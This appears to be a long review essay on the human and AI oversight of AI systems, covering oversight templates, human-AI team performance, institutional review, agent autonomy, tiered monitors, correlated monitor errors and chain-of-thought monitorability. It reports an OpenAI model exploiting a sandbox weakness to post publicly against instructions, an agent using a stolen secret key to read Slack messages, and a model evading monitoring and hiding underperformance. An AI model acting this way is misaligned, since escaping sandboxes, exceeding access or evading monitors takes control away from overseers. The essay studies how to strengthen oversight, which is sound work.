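Gaube and colleagues wrote a template to help organisations check all this. The organisation first describes the task, the AI system, the people who use it and the rules they work under. It then describes the purpose of the oversight, any supporting software, the overseers' skills and authority, and how they report to one another. Finally, for each layer of oversight, it records how people monitor the system, assess risks, decide and intervene. The main benefit is that the organisation can see gaps. For example, a hospital that can't fill in the box for authority can discover the problem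 before it affects a patient.

They tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and head CT. The hiring case concerns an AI system that scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100. It transcribes speech less accurately when the sound is poor, and less accurately still when the applicant's first language isn't English, which can lower the score. A hiring manager checks the sound and the transcription errors for each applicant, a technician compares scores across groups, and compliance officers decide whether reported problems amount to unfairness. When the team documented the roles and decision thresholds, they found a risk that responsibility would be diffused across two designated overseers. For example, the manager could assume the technician's dashboard will show any bias, while the technician assumes the manager has already set aside the bad recordings.

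The insulin case is different because the main overseer is the patient. A pump adjusts the insulin dose based on glucose readings, often while she sleeps, and she can override or suspend it. She has information the pump lacks, because she can feel shaky or sweaty when her blood sugar is low. But the automation may make her less vigilant or mask these symptoms. Because she can't go off shift, she also has to keep the work of oversight small enough to live with.

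These trials are encouraging evidence that the template can be used in a range of domains, but they are weak evidence that it improves oversight. Teams of the paper's co-authors with expertise in each domain filled it in. Nobody compared an organisation that used the template with one that didn't. In the hiring case, the team identified diffused responsibility as a risk but did not observe it happening.

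### What people do when asked to oversee

A template can assign somebody the role of overseer, but that person may not perform it as intended. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops with three participants each. All twelve had grading experience, half in computer science and half in psychology. An OpenAI model had graded two exercises with 41 student answers each, and the participants had 20 minutes to check the grades, or about 15 seconds per answer. They then discussed what they had done and needed. In a second session, each group built a paper mock-up of a better interface.

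Most participants started by grading every answer themselves and comparing the result with the AI's. They knew their job was to oversee, but some fell back into old habits because of how the answers were laid out. They found this approach inefficient and frustrating, and some felt bored, tired or useless. Later they thought of better strategies, such as checking only unusual answers and those with zero or full marks, or looking for students whom the AI had wrongly failed. One participant who looked for such students enjoyed the task more than the others did. Another, who concentrated on answers with full marks, felt bad about taking points away.

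Participants wanted a clear role, insight into the AI's abilities and reasoning, a meaningful contribution, and contact with other people. Two groups removed the accept and reject buttons for individual answers because the buttons encouraged regrading. Another idea was to sort answers by the AI's confidence, so that people could start with the answers that most needed human review. One group added a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with fellow tutors, and another represented the AI as a dancing penguin. Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with a psychological model of good work to produce twelve design considerations on topics such as variety, feedback, autonomy and workload.

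Making oversight pleasant doesn't necessarily make it effective. Some participants considered checking whichever answers were easiest or most fun, which would be a poor way to find errors. Faas and colleagues warn that a human-like AI might make the work less lonely but increase bias. They also didn't test whether any of the designs help people catch more errors, and the participants did the task once, briefly, with no experience of AI grading. The workshops do support the more modest conclusion that experts tend to redo an AI's work when their own role is unclear. In head CT this may not be a bad thing, because a radiologist who reads every scan herself provides a real check, although the hospital saves little of her time. Whether such designs keep people attentive over months is a separate question.

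### Three aims, and the evidence against the hardest one

How well the job has to be designed depends on whether success means the human taking over when the system fails, catching its errors, or doing better with the system than either would alone. According to Gaube and colleagues, taking over requires the radiologist to understand the situation in time. Catching errors also requires that a person can detect the errors and has an effective way to correct them.

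The radiologist imagined earlier shows how much these aims can differ. She corrected 120 of the haemorrhage software's roughly 150 errors but wrongly overruled 20 of its good outputs. That left about 50 errors, a third as many as before, so she succeeded at catching errors. But the trainees made only about 20 errors on the same scans, so she and the software together did worse than a trainee working without it.

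*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of the typical spread of results. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

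The average combines two opposite effects. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues cite a set of experiments that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. The trainees were better than the software on the scans above, so head CT may be one of the more promising cases.

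The workshop participants asked for explanations and confidence scores, but neither made a significant difference to how well people and AI did together. This finding comes from comparing many different experiments, so it doesn't rule out that a good explanation helps in a particular job. But people who design oversight interfaces have reason to test these features before relying on them.

Supporters can answer that oversight doesn't need to achieve the hardest aim. Sterz and colleagues and Gaube and colleagues both take reducing risk as its main purpose. This answer only partly succeeds. For a tool that could run by itself, the relevant comparison is with the AI alone, and where the AI performed better than people, their involvement made its results worse on average. They must have spoiled good outputs more often than they fixed bad ones, so oversight had difficulty even with the aim of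 catching errors.

A stronger defence is that average accuracy is the wrong measure. An overseer who catches one fatal miss but also requests ten needless second looks has lowered accuracy and reduced harm. This is plausible for head CT, but testing it requires experiments that weigh errors by their consequences. More recent evidence on catching errors is mixed. The AI monitor that Fang and colleagues built helped radiologists with some scans but often did more harm than good with others.

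Supporters can also argue that most of the experiments tested only one way of dividing the work. In over 95% of the systems, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so they don't show whether this division helps or hurts. Sterz and colleagues describe another promising division, in which the AI produces a set of answers that very probably includes the right one. If the set contains a single answer, the AI's decision stands. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. This improved accuracy on certain tasks.

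The pooled experiments are at least three years old and most took place outside real workplaces, so they can't show how today's systems would do. But if the pattern holds, this view will become harder to defend as AI improves, because there will be fewer tasks where the person is better and more where her interventions make the results worse.

### The research agenda

In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report the questions that the working groups at the 2025 Dagstuhl seminar left open. The group on human factors called many of its problems "old human factors wine in a new bottle" because automation researchers have studied attention, workload, training and bias for decades. It was less clear whether findings about people who monitor a running system also apply to auditors, who may need different tools.

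The technical group saw defining a safe fallback state as a central problem. Another group discussed a remote operator who oversees many autonomous vehicles and steps in only when one escalates a problem. A vehicle might be able to stop somewhere safe, though participants questioned whether a safe state always exists. An equivalent is harder to define in hiring, since pausing the system also affects applicants. The technical group also wanted long-running evaluations and ways to measure how much human effort oversight takes.

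The lawyers concluded that legal criteria alone can't determine how much oversight is enough, and that someone has to make a value judgement about the remaining risk. They also asked whether the EU's AI Act permits highly autonomous systems in high-risk settings, and on what terms a company may outsource oversight. Another group proposed comparing different interfaces and measuring results at the level of the organisation, the overseer and the AI system. The participants planned to develop software that would make oversight testable.

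Gaube and colleagues, whose framework grew out of the seminar, add two questions that test the view. The first is how overseers can keep their expertise when the AI does the work that used to build it. The second is when it is reasonable to give people responsibility for oversight, and what should happen where they can't do it meaningfully. Better job design can't solve that last problem, so an organisation would have to restrict what the system does or not use it.

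## The view that institutions and limits on use must replace reliance on individual overseers

Some AI systems may be impossible for one person to oversee, however well an employer designs the job. Critics of individual oversight think this is usually the case. They argue that requiring a person to check each output in such cases makes flawed systems look safe enough to use and puts the blame on the overseer when those systems fail. On this view, the most important decisions come earlier, when an institution chooses whether to adopt a system and what to let it do.

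### What oversight policies assume

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents on how people should oversee such algorithms. Of these, 23 are proposed or passed laws, eight are official guidance, and ten concern controversial risk scores in US criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen emphasise a person's discretion to depart from the algorithm's advice, and seven require "meaningful" human input.

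Green argues that none of these approaches works reliably. An agency can get around a restriction on solely automated decisions by having somebody rubber-stamp them. Discretion helps only if people know when to use it, and they often don't. Police in London judged the matches from a facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. US judges made the opposite mistake by frequently overriding algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant before trial. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

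Policies that require meaningful human input don't define it precisely, but they suggest that overseers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and avoid depending on it. Overseers in most high-stakes settings can already disagree. Explanations can make people trust wrong outputs more, and automation bias persists even after people are trained. The task also conflicts with the usual reason for adopting an algorithm, which is that it predicts better than the staff who are then asked to find its mistakes.

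The other flaw is that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it gives false reassurance. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided that they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular because a score that never changes a sentence is useless, and the court's worries about errors and due process still apply to one that does.

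This evidence supports a slightly weaker claim than Green's. He summarises many studies without pooling their results, and he cites one in which child welfare staff did override many of an algorithm's errors. The later analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did better than either alone on tasks where people alone outperformed AI alone. Saying that people can't oversee algorithms is therefore too strong, but nobody should assume that they can without testing it. Green's criticism also applies only to people who judge individual outputs as they appear, and not to a safety officer who reviews a year of results.

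### The overseer as a moral crumple zone

When oversight fails, the nearest human operator often takes the blame despite having had limited control over the system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation.

Air traffic control was an example of well-designed oversight, but aviation also provides one of her clearest cases. In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the flight computer gave primary control to the pilots and dropped the protections that normally prevent a stall. One of the pilots pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. The controls gave neither pilot any physical sign of what the other was doing. When the wings reached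 an extreme angle, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning started again. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

French investigators listed several causes, including the system's feedback and the crew's training, but American news coverage focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on this plane. Elish also points out that regulators certify an autopilot as working if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Under that standard, if the handover then goes wrong, the failure can only be the pilot's.

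Elish doesn't deny that the pilots made a fatal mistake, but she objects to explanations that stop there. She also notes that automation has made flying much safer overall, and that operators don't always get the blame. When software in the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses, the manufacturer took the blame, partly because investigators had months to work before the story became public. A few chosen cases can't show how common moral crumple zones are, but they do show how one could arise in head CT. If a radiologist has ten seconds per scan and misses a bleed that the tool also missed, her name is on the report, and the manager who set the pace isn't mentioned.

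### Making the institution justify the system first

Green wants to put responsibility back on the people who choose the system, so he proposes two stages of review before a government agency can use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. In the first, the agency must explain in writing why the algorithm is appropriate. Green considers some uses, such as police facial recognition, unacceptable however accurate the algorithm is. For other uses, whether an algorithm is appropriate depends on how much the decision needs human discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes.

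| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, mainly or entirely | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also show that the combination works. Green suggests quick laboratory experiments with ordinary people, then experiments with practitioners. The agency also needs a plan to monitor the results after adoption, such as by tracking whether overrides differ by race. In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and can reject the proposal. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a similar process for surveillance technology, which city departments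 can't use without the council's approval.

Although the proposal is for governments, a hospital could apply the first stage to the haemorrhage tool. Whether a scan shows blood is mostly a factual question, so answering it takes little discretion. But the tool missed over four times as many haemorrhages as the trainees did, which puts it in the top left of the table. The hospital would keep its radiologists in charge of diagnosis and, before buying the tool, test whether they catch its errors when working at the planned pace. If they didn't, the hospital would have to slow the pace, change the tool's role or do without it.

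In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) also wants institutions to justify their systems, but he focuses more on checking the overseers. He borrows the sociologist Piotr Sztompka's idea that democracies earn trust by building in distrust, for example through elections and courts. Overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, so oversight shouldn't depend on any one of them. He distinguishes first-degree overseers, who can change a decision before it takes effect, from second-degree overseers, who review or correct it afterwards.

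His six principles are fairly easy to apply to a hospital. The hospital would have to justify using the tool and show that its overseers are competent (justification). It would change its outside auditor every few years, so that the auditor has less reason to please the hospital (periodical mandates). More than one person would make important judgements (collective decisions), and no single oversight body could take over all the others' powers (limited competence). Patients could appeal or sue (justiciability and accountability). The hospital would publish how its oversight works and how well its overseers perform (transparency).

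Laux expects these principles to help more reliably with bad incentives than with incompetence. Rotation, for example, may remove an auditor just as she has learned the job. Groups can correct individual mistakes but can also amplify them. He also sees a difficulty with demanding proof that oversight works, because people can agree that fewer deaths is a good result but disagree about what makes a decision fair. A written justification could therefore give an illusion of certainty. His principles come from democratic theory, and he doesn't test whether they make oversight of AI more effective.

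### Systems that nobody can oversee

The more radical claim is that nobody should deploy a system that people can't oversee, and AI agents are the main example. *Agentic AI has a Human Oversight Problem* (Passi, 2025) argues that effective human oversight of agents is currently infeasible because agents are difficult to observe, auditing their decisions depends on context, and there is a gap between the goal, the plan and its execution.

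Suppose a hospital tells an agent to clear its backlog of follow-up scans. The agent plans to remove duplicate bookings, then cancels the second of two scans that a doctor ordered a day apart to see whether a bleed was growing. The goal and the plan both look reasonable. To catch the error, a reviewer would have to find that one cancellation among hundreds and know why the doctor wanted two scans. Someone might press the stop button too late. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that kill switches and rollbacks may not work for agents, and that some of their actions may be irreversible.

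Even if this is right, it doesn't rule out using agents. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, treat failure as a normal part of agentic systems and make recommendations to the organisations that build and deploy them. They discuss auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it in real time and steering it along the way.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue for a firm limit on how autonomous AI agents should be. They rank AI systems on five levels by how much the model controls. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between branches of the program. At the third, it chooses which tool to use and how, and at the fourth, which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, full autonomy, it writes and runs new code. On the first four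 levels, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. A fully autonomous agent could create a security breach that its developers never foresaw.

Mitchell and colleagues considered 14 values, including privacy, safety and efficiency, and concluded that the more control people give up, the greater the risks to them. They recommend semi-autonomous agents instead of fully autonomous ones. As a warning, they cite a false alarm in which US computers indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and people found the error by checking other warning systems.

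Their argument rests on product descriptions and earlier research, and they didn't measure how often agents at each level cause harm. They say that full autonomy has no clear benefit, but their analysis suggests that efficiency and assistance can improve with autonomy. They also leave the limit unclear. A coding agent that writes and runs programs inside a sealed test environment is at the top level of their scale, but they also define full autonomy as running code "beyond predefined constraints", which this agent can't do while the environment stays sealed. The second definition seems more useful because developers can use it to decide what to build and test.

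### What institutions still depend on

One objection is that institutions consist of people, who can also be careless, biased or captured by the industry they audit. Institutions need monitoring data too, and radiologists' reports will mislead a review board if automation bias has distorted them. Institutions can also make bad choices. In Green's own example, Detroit's police adopted a facial recognition system that their chief admitted was wrong 96% of the time, and officers then arrested a man because of a false match.

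This objection is correct, but institutions still have advantages over individual overseers. A review board has weeks to decide, doesn't have to stay alert through a night shift, and can order an experiment or get independent diagnoses for a random sample of scans. If it must publish its reasons, outsiders can also find its mistakes more easily. The objection does show that institutions can't entirely replace the other approaches. The board needs continuous measurement to know whether its decision still holds, and someone on the ward who can stop the tool immediately.

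### The cost of saying no

Refusing to deploy a system can also do harm. Green accepts evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately and fairly than public servants, so rejecting one may leave people with worse decisions. He rightly replies that an agency can pursue other reforms instead of keeping things as they are, but those reforms may take years or never happen. For AI agents, even requiring effective oversight could amount to refusing to deploy them. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the cost of oversight can undermine the reason for using an autonomous system.

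A limit on use can often keep much of the benefit. A hospital could let the haemorrhage tool move suspicious scans up the queue but require a radiologist to read every scan in full. Most patients with a bleed would get a faster diagnosis. Those whose bleed the tool missed might wait longer while others moved ahead of them, so the hospital could also set a maximum waiting time. The hospital would lose the time it might have saved by letting the tool clear normal scans by itself.

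*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a similar compromise for agents, in which people make decisions at set points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, and can relax the approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This is more practical than a ban, but a good record covers only one version of an agent under past conditions. If the developer updates the model or the hospital gives it new tools, the old record is weaker evidence, and the hospital should restore the approval requirements until it has tested the agent again.

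## The view that AI systems must do most of the monitoring

Asking a person to approve an agent's risky actions works only if she has time to read them. An agent clearing a hospital's backlog of scans could change 5,000 bookings in an afternoon, and a clerk checking one a minute would need about two working weeks to review them. Supporters of AI monitoring would therefore leave the routine checking to AI systems. Many organisations already use agents, and without AI monitors, most of what those agents do may go unchecked.

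Some work also exceeds the reviewer's expertise. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Few overseers could tell a correct proof of that kind from one with a subtle mistake. Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people tended to worsen a stronger AI's results is consistent with this.

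Long tasks are harder still to oversee, because each step can look harmless even when the whole sequence is harmful. OpenAI had the same model work on a public contest in training small language models and told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The contest's instructions were to post results on GitHub, a public website for code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment that should have kept it off the internet, and then posted the results on GitHub. An overseer approving one command at a time would have had to work out where the commands were leading. After incidents like this, OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the full sequence of steps, called the trajectory.

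### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the use of AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge well or quickly enough by themselves. It relies on the fact that confirming a fault is often easier than finding one. Suppose an agent rewrites the hospital's booking software. The manager can't read 3,000 lines of code, but a second AI system could point to the one line that cancels duplicate scans without asking a doctor, and she could test that line on a few old bookings. The weakness of this approach is that if the second system overlooks the line, she will probably never see it.

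Researchers have proposed several versions of this. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's mistakes. In process supervision, the supervisor checks every step of the reasoning, not just the final answer.

A weaker supervisor may also be able to improve a stronger system. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained larger language models on answers from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, passing the 79.2% scored by their supervisors, which had already been trained on the tasks. The gains were largest on tasks where the two models' answers had differed most at the start. The experiment tested training rather than the monitoring of a live agent, but it suggests that a weak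 supervisor is most useful when it has knowledge the stronger system lacks.

### From the log to a human decision

A tiered arrangement reserves human attention, the scarcest resource, for the cases that most need it. It starts with a log of the agent's instructions, reasoning and actions. If the log is incomplete, every later tier works less well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's flagship model, gives an example. Some outside customers use an interface that treats each request separately, so the monitor still checks their requests but can't link them into one trajectory or pause the conversation automatically.

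A filter that takes little compute then checks the whole log. For example, OpenAI's system for catching misuse by customers has a fast classifier that only decides whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model checks whether the content breaks the rules. The first filter can raise many false alarms but must miss very little, because no later step checks what it doesn't flag.

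The stronger monitor costs more per case, so it should review fewer cases. OpenAI runs a separate system to catch agents that exceed their instructions, for example by moving sensitive data without authorisation. This system also has two layers, and the first is meant to have a higher hit rate than the second. The system assigns each problem a priority and pages OpenAI's security team for those with the top priority. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams.

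The last step is intervention. OpenAI's monitor can pause or end a conversation, and in some products the user can review what happened and let the agent continue. But the agent doesn't wait for the monitor to check each action. OpenAI warns in *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, that an action may be complete before the monitor flags it, and that stopping the agent doesn't undo it. OpenAI closed the GitHub post quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. For irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file, the check has to come first, even if it slows the agent down.

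OpenAI tightened its controls after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. It now monitors all internal use of Astra that involves tools, including training runs and tests. It also monitors most outside use that involves tools, and says this takes significant computing power.

The system card also shows how many alerts such a monitor might produce. OpenAI had Astra and an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, each redo the last turn of 54,218 past tasks that employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. The tools were simulated, and OpenAI's monitor graded the results for severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. In one such case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times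 at level 3 and Sol 73 times, and it flagged neither model at level 4.

Astra received milder flags, at level 1 or 2, far more often, on 13.62% of the tasks, or about 7,400. At two minutes per flag, a person could review the severe ones in a little over an hour, but the mild ones would take about 250 hours. People can therefore keep up only if they trust the monitor's grading, and a serious case that it grades as mild may go unread by a person for a long time.

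These flags aren't confirmed violations, and counting them doesn't show how many problems the monitor missed. A test described in OpenAI's July account comes closer to measuring that. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the long-running model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is encouraging, but OpenAI gives no numbers, and because it designed the safeguards after seeing these failures, the test is weaker evidence of how well they would catch unfamiliar kinds of failure.

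### The arithmetic of rare harm

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day and 10 of them are harmful. Its AI monitor has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which sounds excellent. On an average day it produces:

true alerts = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alerts = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. Reviewing all the alerts at two minutes each takes about 34 hours, more than four people can do in an eight-hour day. As in head CT, a flag is less likely to be correct when the condition is rare, and here only one action in 100,000 is harmful. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to drop to about 0.001%.

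A second tier of monitoring can reduce the work. Suppose a stronger monitor re-examines every flag, keeps 90% of the real ones and dismisses 99% of the false ones. People then receive about 19 alerts a day, nearly half of them real, and can review them in 37 minutes. But the company now misses about three harmful actions every two days instead of one. That is probably an acceptable tradeoff if people could not have spent 34 hours a day reviewing alerts anyway.

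The second monitor may dismiss fewer than 99% of the false alerts, though, because it sees only actions that already looked suspicious to the first and may make the same mistakes. If it dismisses only half of them, 500 false alerts a day remain, or nearly 17 hours of work.

The company would also struggle to find out whether the hit rate is 95%. With one monitor, only about one in two million of the unflagged actions is harmful. A person who checked 1,000 of these at random every day would expect to find a harmful one about every five and a half years.

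### Monitors that make the same mistakes

If missing harmful actions is the bigger worry, the company can run two monitors on everything and raise an alert when either flags an action. Suppose each misses 5% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, both miss the same action only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. With 10 harmful actions a day, one would get past both monitors about every 40 days. If they always miss the same actions, the second monitor doesn't help, and the pair still misses 5%, or about one harmful action every two days.

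Most real pairs would fall in between. Let p be the share of harmful actions that each monitor misses and ρ the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. Then

share missed by both = p² + ρ·p(1 − p).

With p = 5% and ρ = 0.5, 2.6% of harmful actions get past both monitors, about ten times the share that would get past two independent monitors. The table compares the arrangements, assuming the same 10 harmful actions a day.

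| Arrangement | Harmful actions missed per day | False alerts per day | Human review per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 0.5 | 1,000 | 34 hours |
| A stronger monitor rechecks each flag | 1.45 | 10 | 37 minutes |
| Either of two monitors can raise an alert; independent errors | 0.025 | 2,000 | 67 hours |
| Either of two monitors can raise an alert; identical errors | 0.5 | 1,000 | 34 hours |

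There is good evidence that language models' errors are far from independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analyzed models' multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one covering 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers, they would have agreed about 13% and 33% of the time.

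Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these factors. They found a similar pattern when 20 models rated how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions.

Some of the models then judged the others' answers. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. An AI monitor could likewise approve an agent's mistake because it shares the misunderstanding that caused it.

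This doesn't directly give a value for ρ. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than if they chose at random. Kim and colleagues' main measure also covers only questions that both models got wrong, but a company needs to know how often one monitor catches what the other misses.

Goel and colleagues used a measure that comes closer. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, purely by chance. The measure takes the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that is possible:

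κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models were both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, κ would be 0.5. For two equally accurate models, this simple version of κ equals the correlation ρ above. Goel and colleagues refined it to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for each model's confidence.

They applied the measure to 130 models on two sets of hard questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped.

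Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to up to 8,707 questions, without access to the correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% against 51%). Across all nine judges, models that were more similar to the judge received higher marks, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65).

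Both papers use models from early 2025 or before and mostly test exam questions, so neither can show how often two current monitors would overlook the same harmful action by an agent. Goel and colleagues also concede that they found a correlation, not proof that similarity causes the bias. The most important finding for this view is that models' mistakes overlapped more as accuracy increased. A company that replaces both of its monitors with more accurate ones may therefore reduce each one's misses but gain less than it expects from having two.

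Buying the second monitor from another supplier may help only a little. In Kim and colleagues' results, having the same developer raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points on one leaderboard and 2 on the other, but most of the agreement remained when the developers were different. Using different kinds of evidence looks more promising. A fixed rule could stop an agent from cancelling any scan that a doctor ordered, even if a language model approved the cancellation. For some misuse, OpenAI uses classifiers that examine the model's internal activity instead of its words. It also trains its classifiers separately from training the model to refuse dangerous biology requests, so that the two safeguards are less likely to fail together.

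### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before they answer or act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines a chain-of-thought monitor as an automated system that reads this text, along with other relevant information, and flags anything suspicious or potentially harmful. This approach relies on developers rewarding the final result and mostly not training the reasoning directly, so the reasoning may contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave.

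Reading an agent's reasoning can resolve cases that its actions leave ambiguous. If an agent does badly on a safety research task, its reasoning might show whether it was unable to do better or wasn't trying, even if its actions don't. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs.

The method works only as long as the text reflects what drives the model's behaviour. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, warned that changes in training or data, or simply larger models, could weaken this link. The Frontier Model Forum, in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), advises developers to avoid training the reasoning to "look nice", all else being equal. A model trained that way could learn to write acceptable reasoning while behaving as badly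 as before. (The forum is an industry body for AI developers.)

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitoring had become less reliable with Astra. In tests from Guan and colleagues' work, a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, acted as the monitor and answered questions about what Astra had done. When the monitor saw only the reasoning, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths. It also generally did worse on Astra when it saw both reasoning and actions, as OpenAI's live system does. It did better on Astra only when it saw just the actions.

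The main reason is that Astra writes less, sometimes almost nothing. Longer reasoning closed much, but not all, of the gap. In one test using health questions, the researchers added information that changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification.

Astra also relies less on written reasoning than Sol does. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured which competition maths problems models could solve without writing out any reasoning, and rated each problem's difficulty by how long a person would need to solve it. Sol succeeded half the time on problems that would take a person 3.6 minutes, and Astra on problems that would take 30.9 minutes. AISI cautions that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data. If the result holds, Astra can do a much wider range of tasks without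 producing any reasoning for a monitor to read.

Astra also has more control over its reasoning. OpenAI told the models how to format their reasoning, for example by writing only in lower-case letters. When the reasoning was of similar length, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, against 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5. OpenAI had presented the inability to do this as a safety advantage in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, but that reassurance is now out of date. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded, and OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert underperformance in tests.

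OpenAI released Astra anyway because it found the model better behaved than Sol, and because it regards good behaviour as the main protection and monitoring as an additional one. It also expects many highly destructive actions to be obvious without the model's written reasoning. This argument is reasonable for actions like deleting a database but weaker for subtle misbehaviour, where written reasoning was supposed to help most.

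The fall in monitorability also makes the evidence of good behaviour harder to interpret. Astra received 34 severe flags and Sol received 73. Astra may have misbehaved less, the monitor may have missed more of its misbehaviour, or both. For missed cases to explain the whole difference, the share of misbehaviour the monitor caught would have to be less than half as large for Astra as for Sol. That seems unlikely, and OpenAI reports improvement in other tests too, but the true difference in misbehaviour could be smaller than the difference in flags.

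OpenAI hasn't established why Astra gained so much control over its reasoning. The company is fairly confident that it didn't significantly reward or penalise the reasoning directly, and quite confident that the model's new architecture isn't responsible. Astra uses "looped" Transformers, which pass internal calculations through the same layers repeatedly before the model writes anything. The safety experts whom Fortune (2026) interviewed were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could follow how a model reasoned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

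Another problem is that customers may see only a summary of the model's reasoning. In AISI's longest simulated cybersecurity tasks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing. If that also happens in ordinary use, a hospital running its own monitor on Astra would have to rely mainly on the model's actions.

### What would settle whether AI monitors are reliable

Random checks find too few missed harms, so the most direct test is to plant actions that the testers already know are harmful. About 1,200 planted actions, a manageable number, would be enough to show with 95% confidence that two monitors jointly miss no more than 0.25% of such actions, provided none got past both. Making the planted actions realistic and varied is harder, especially since some models can recognise tests. Someone other than the monitors' developers should write them, because developers tend to test for the failures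 they already know about.

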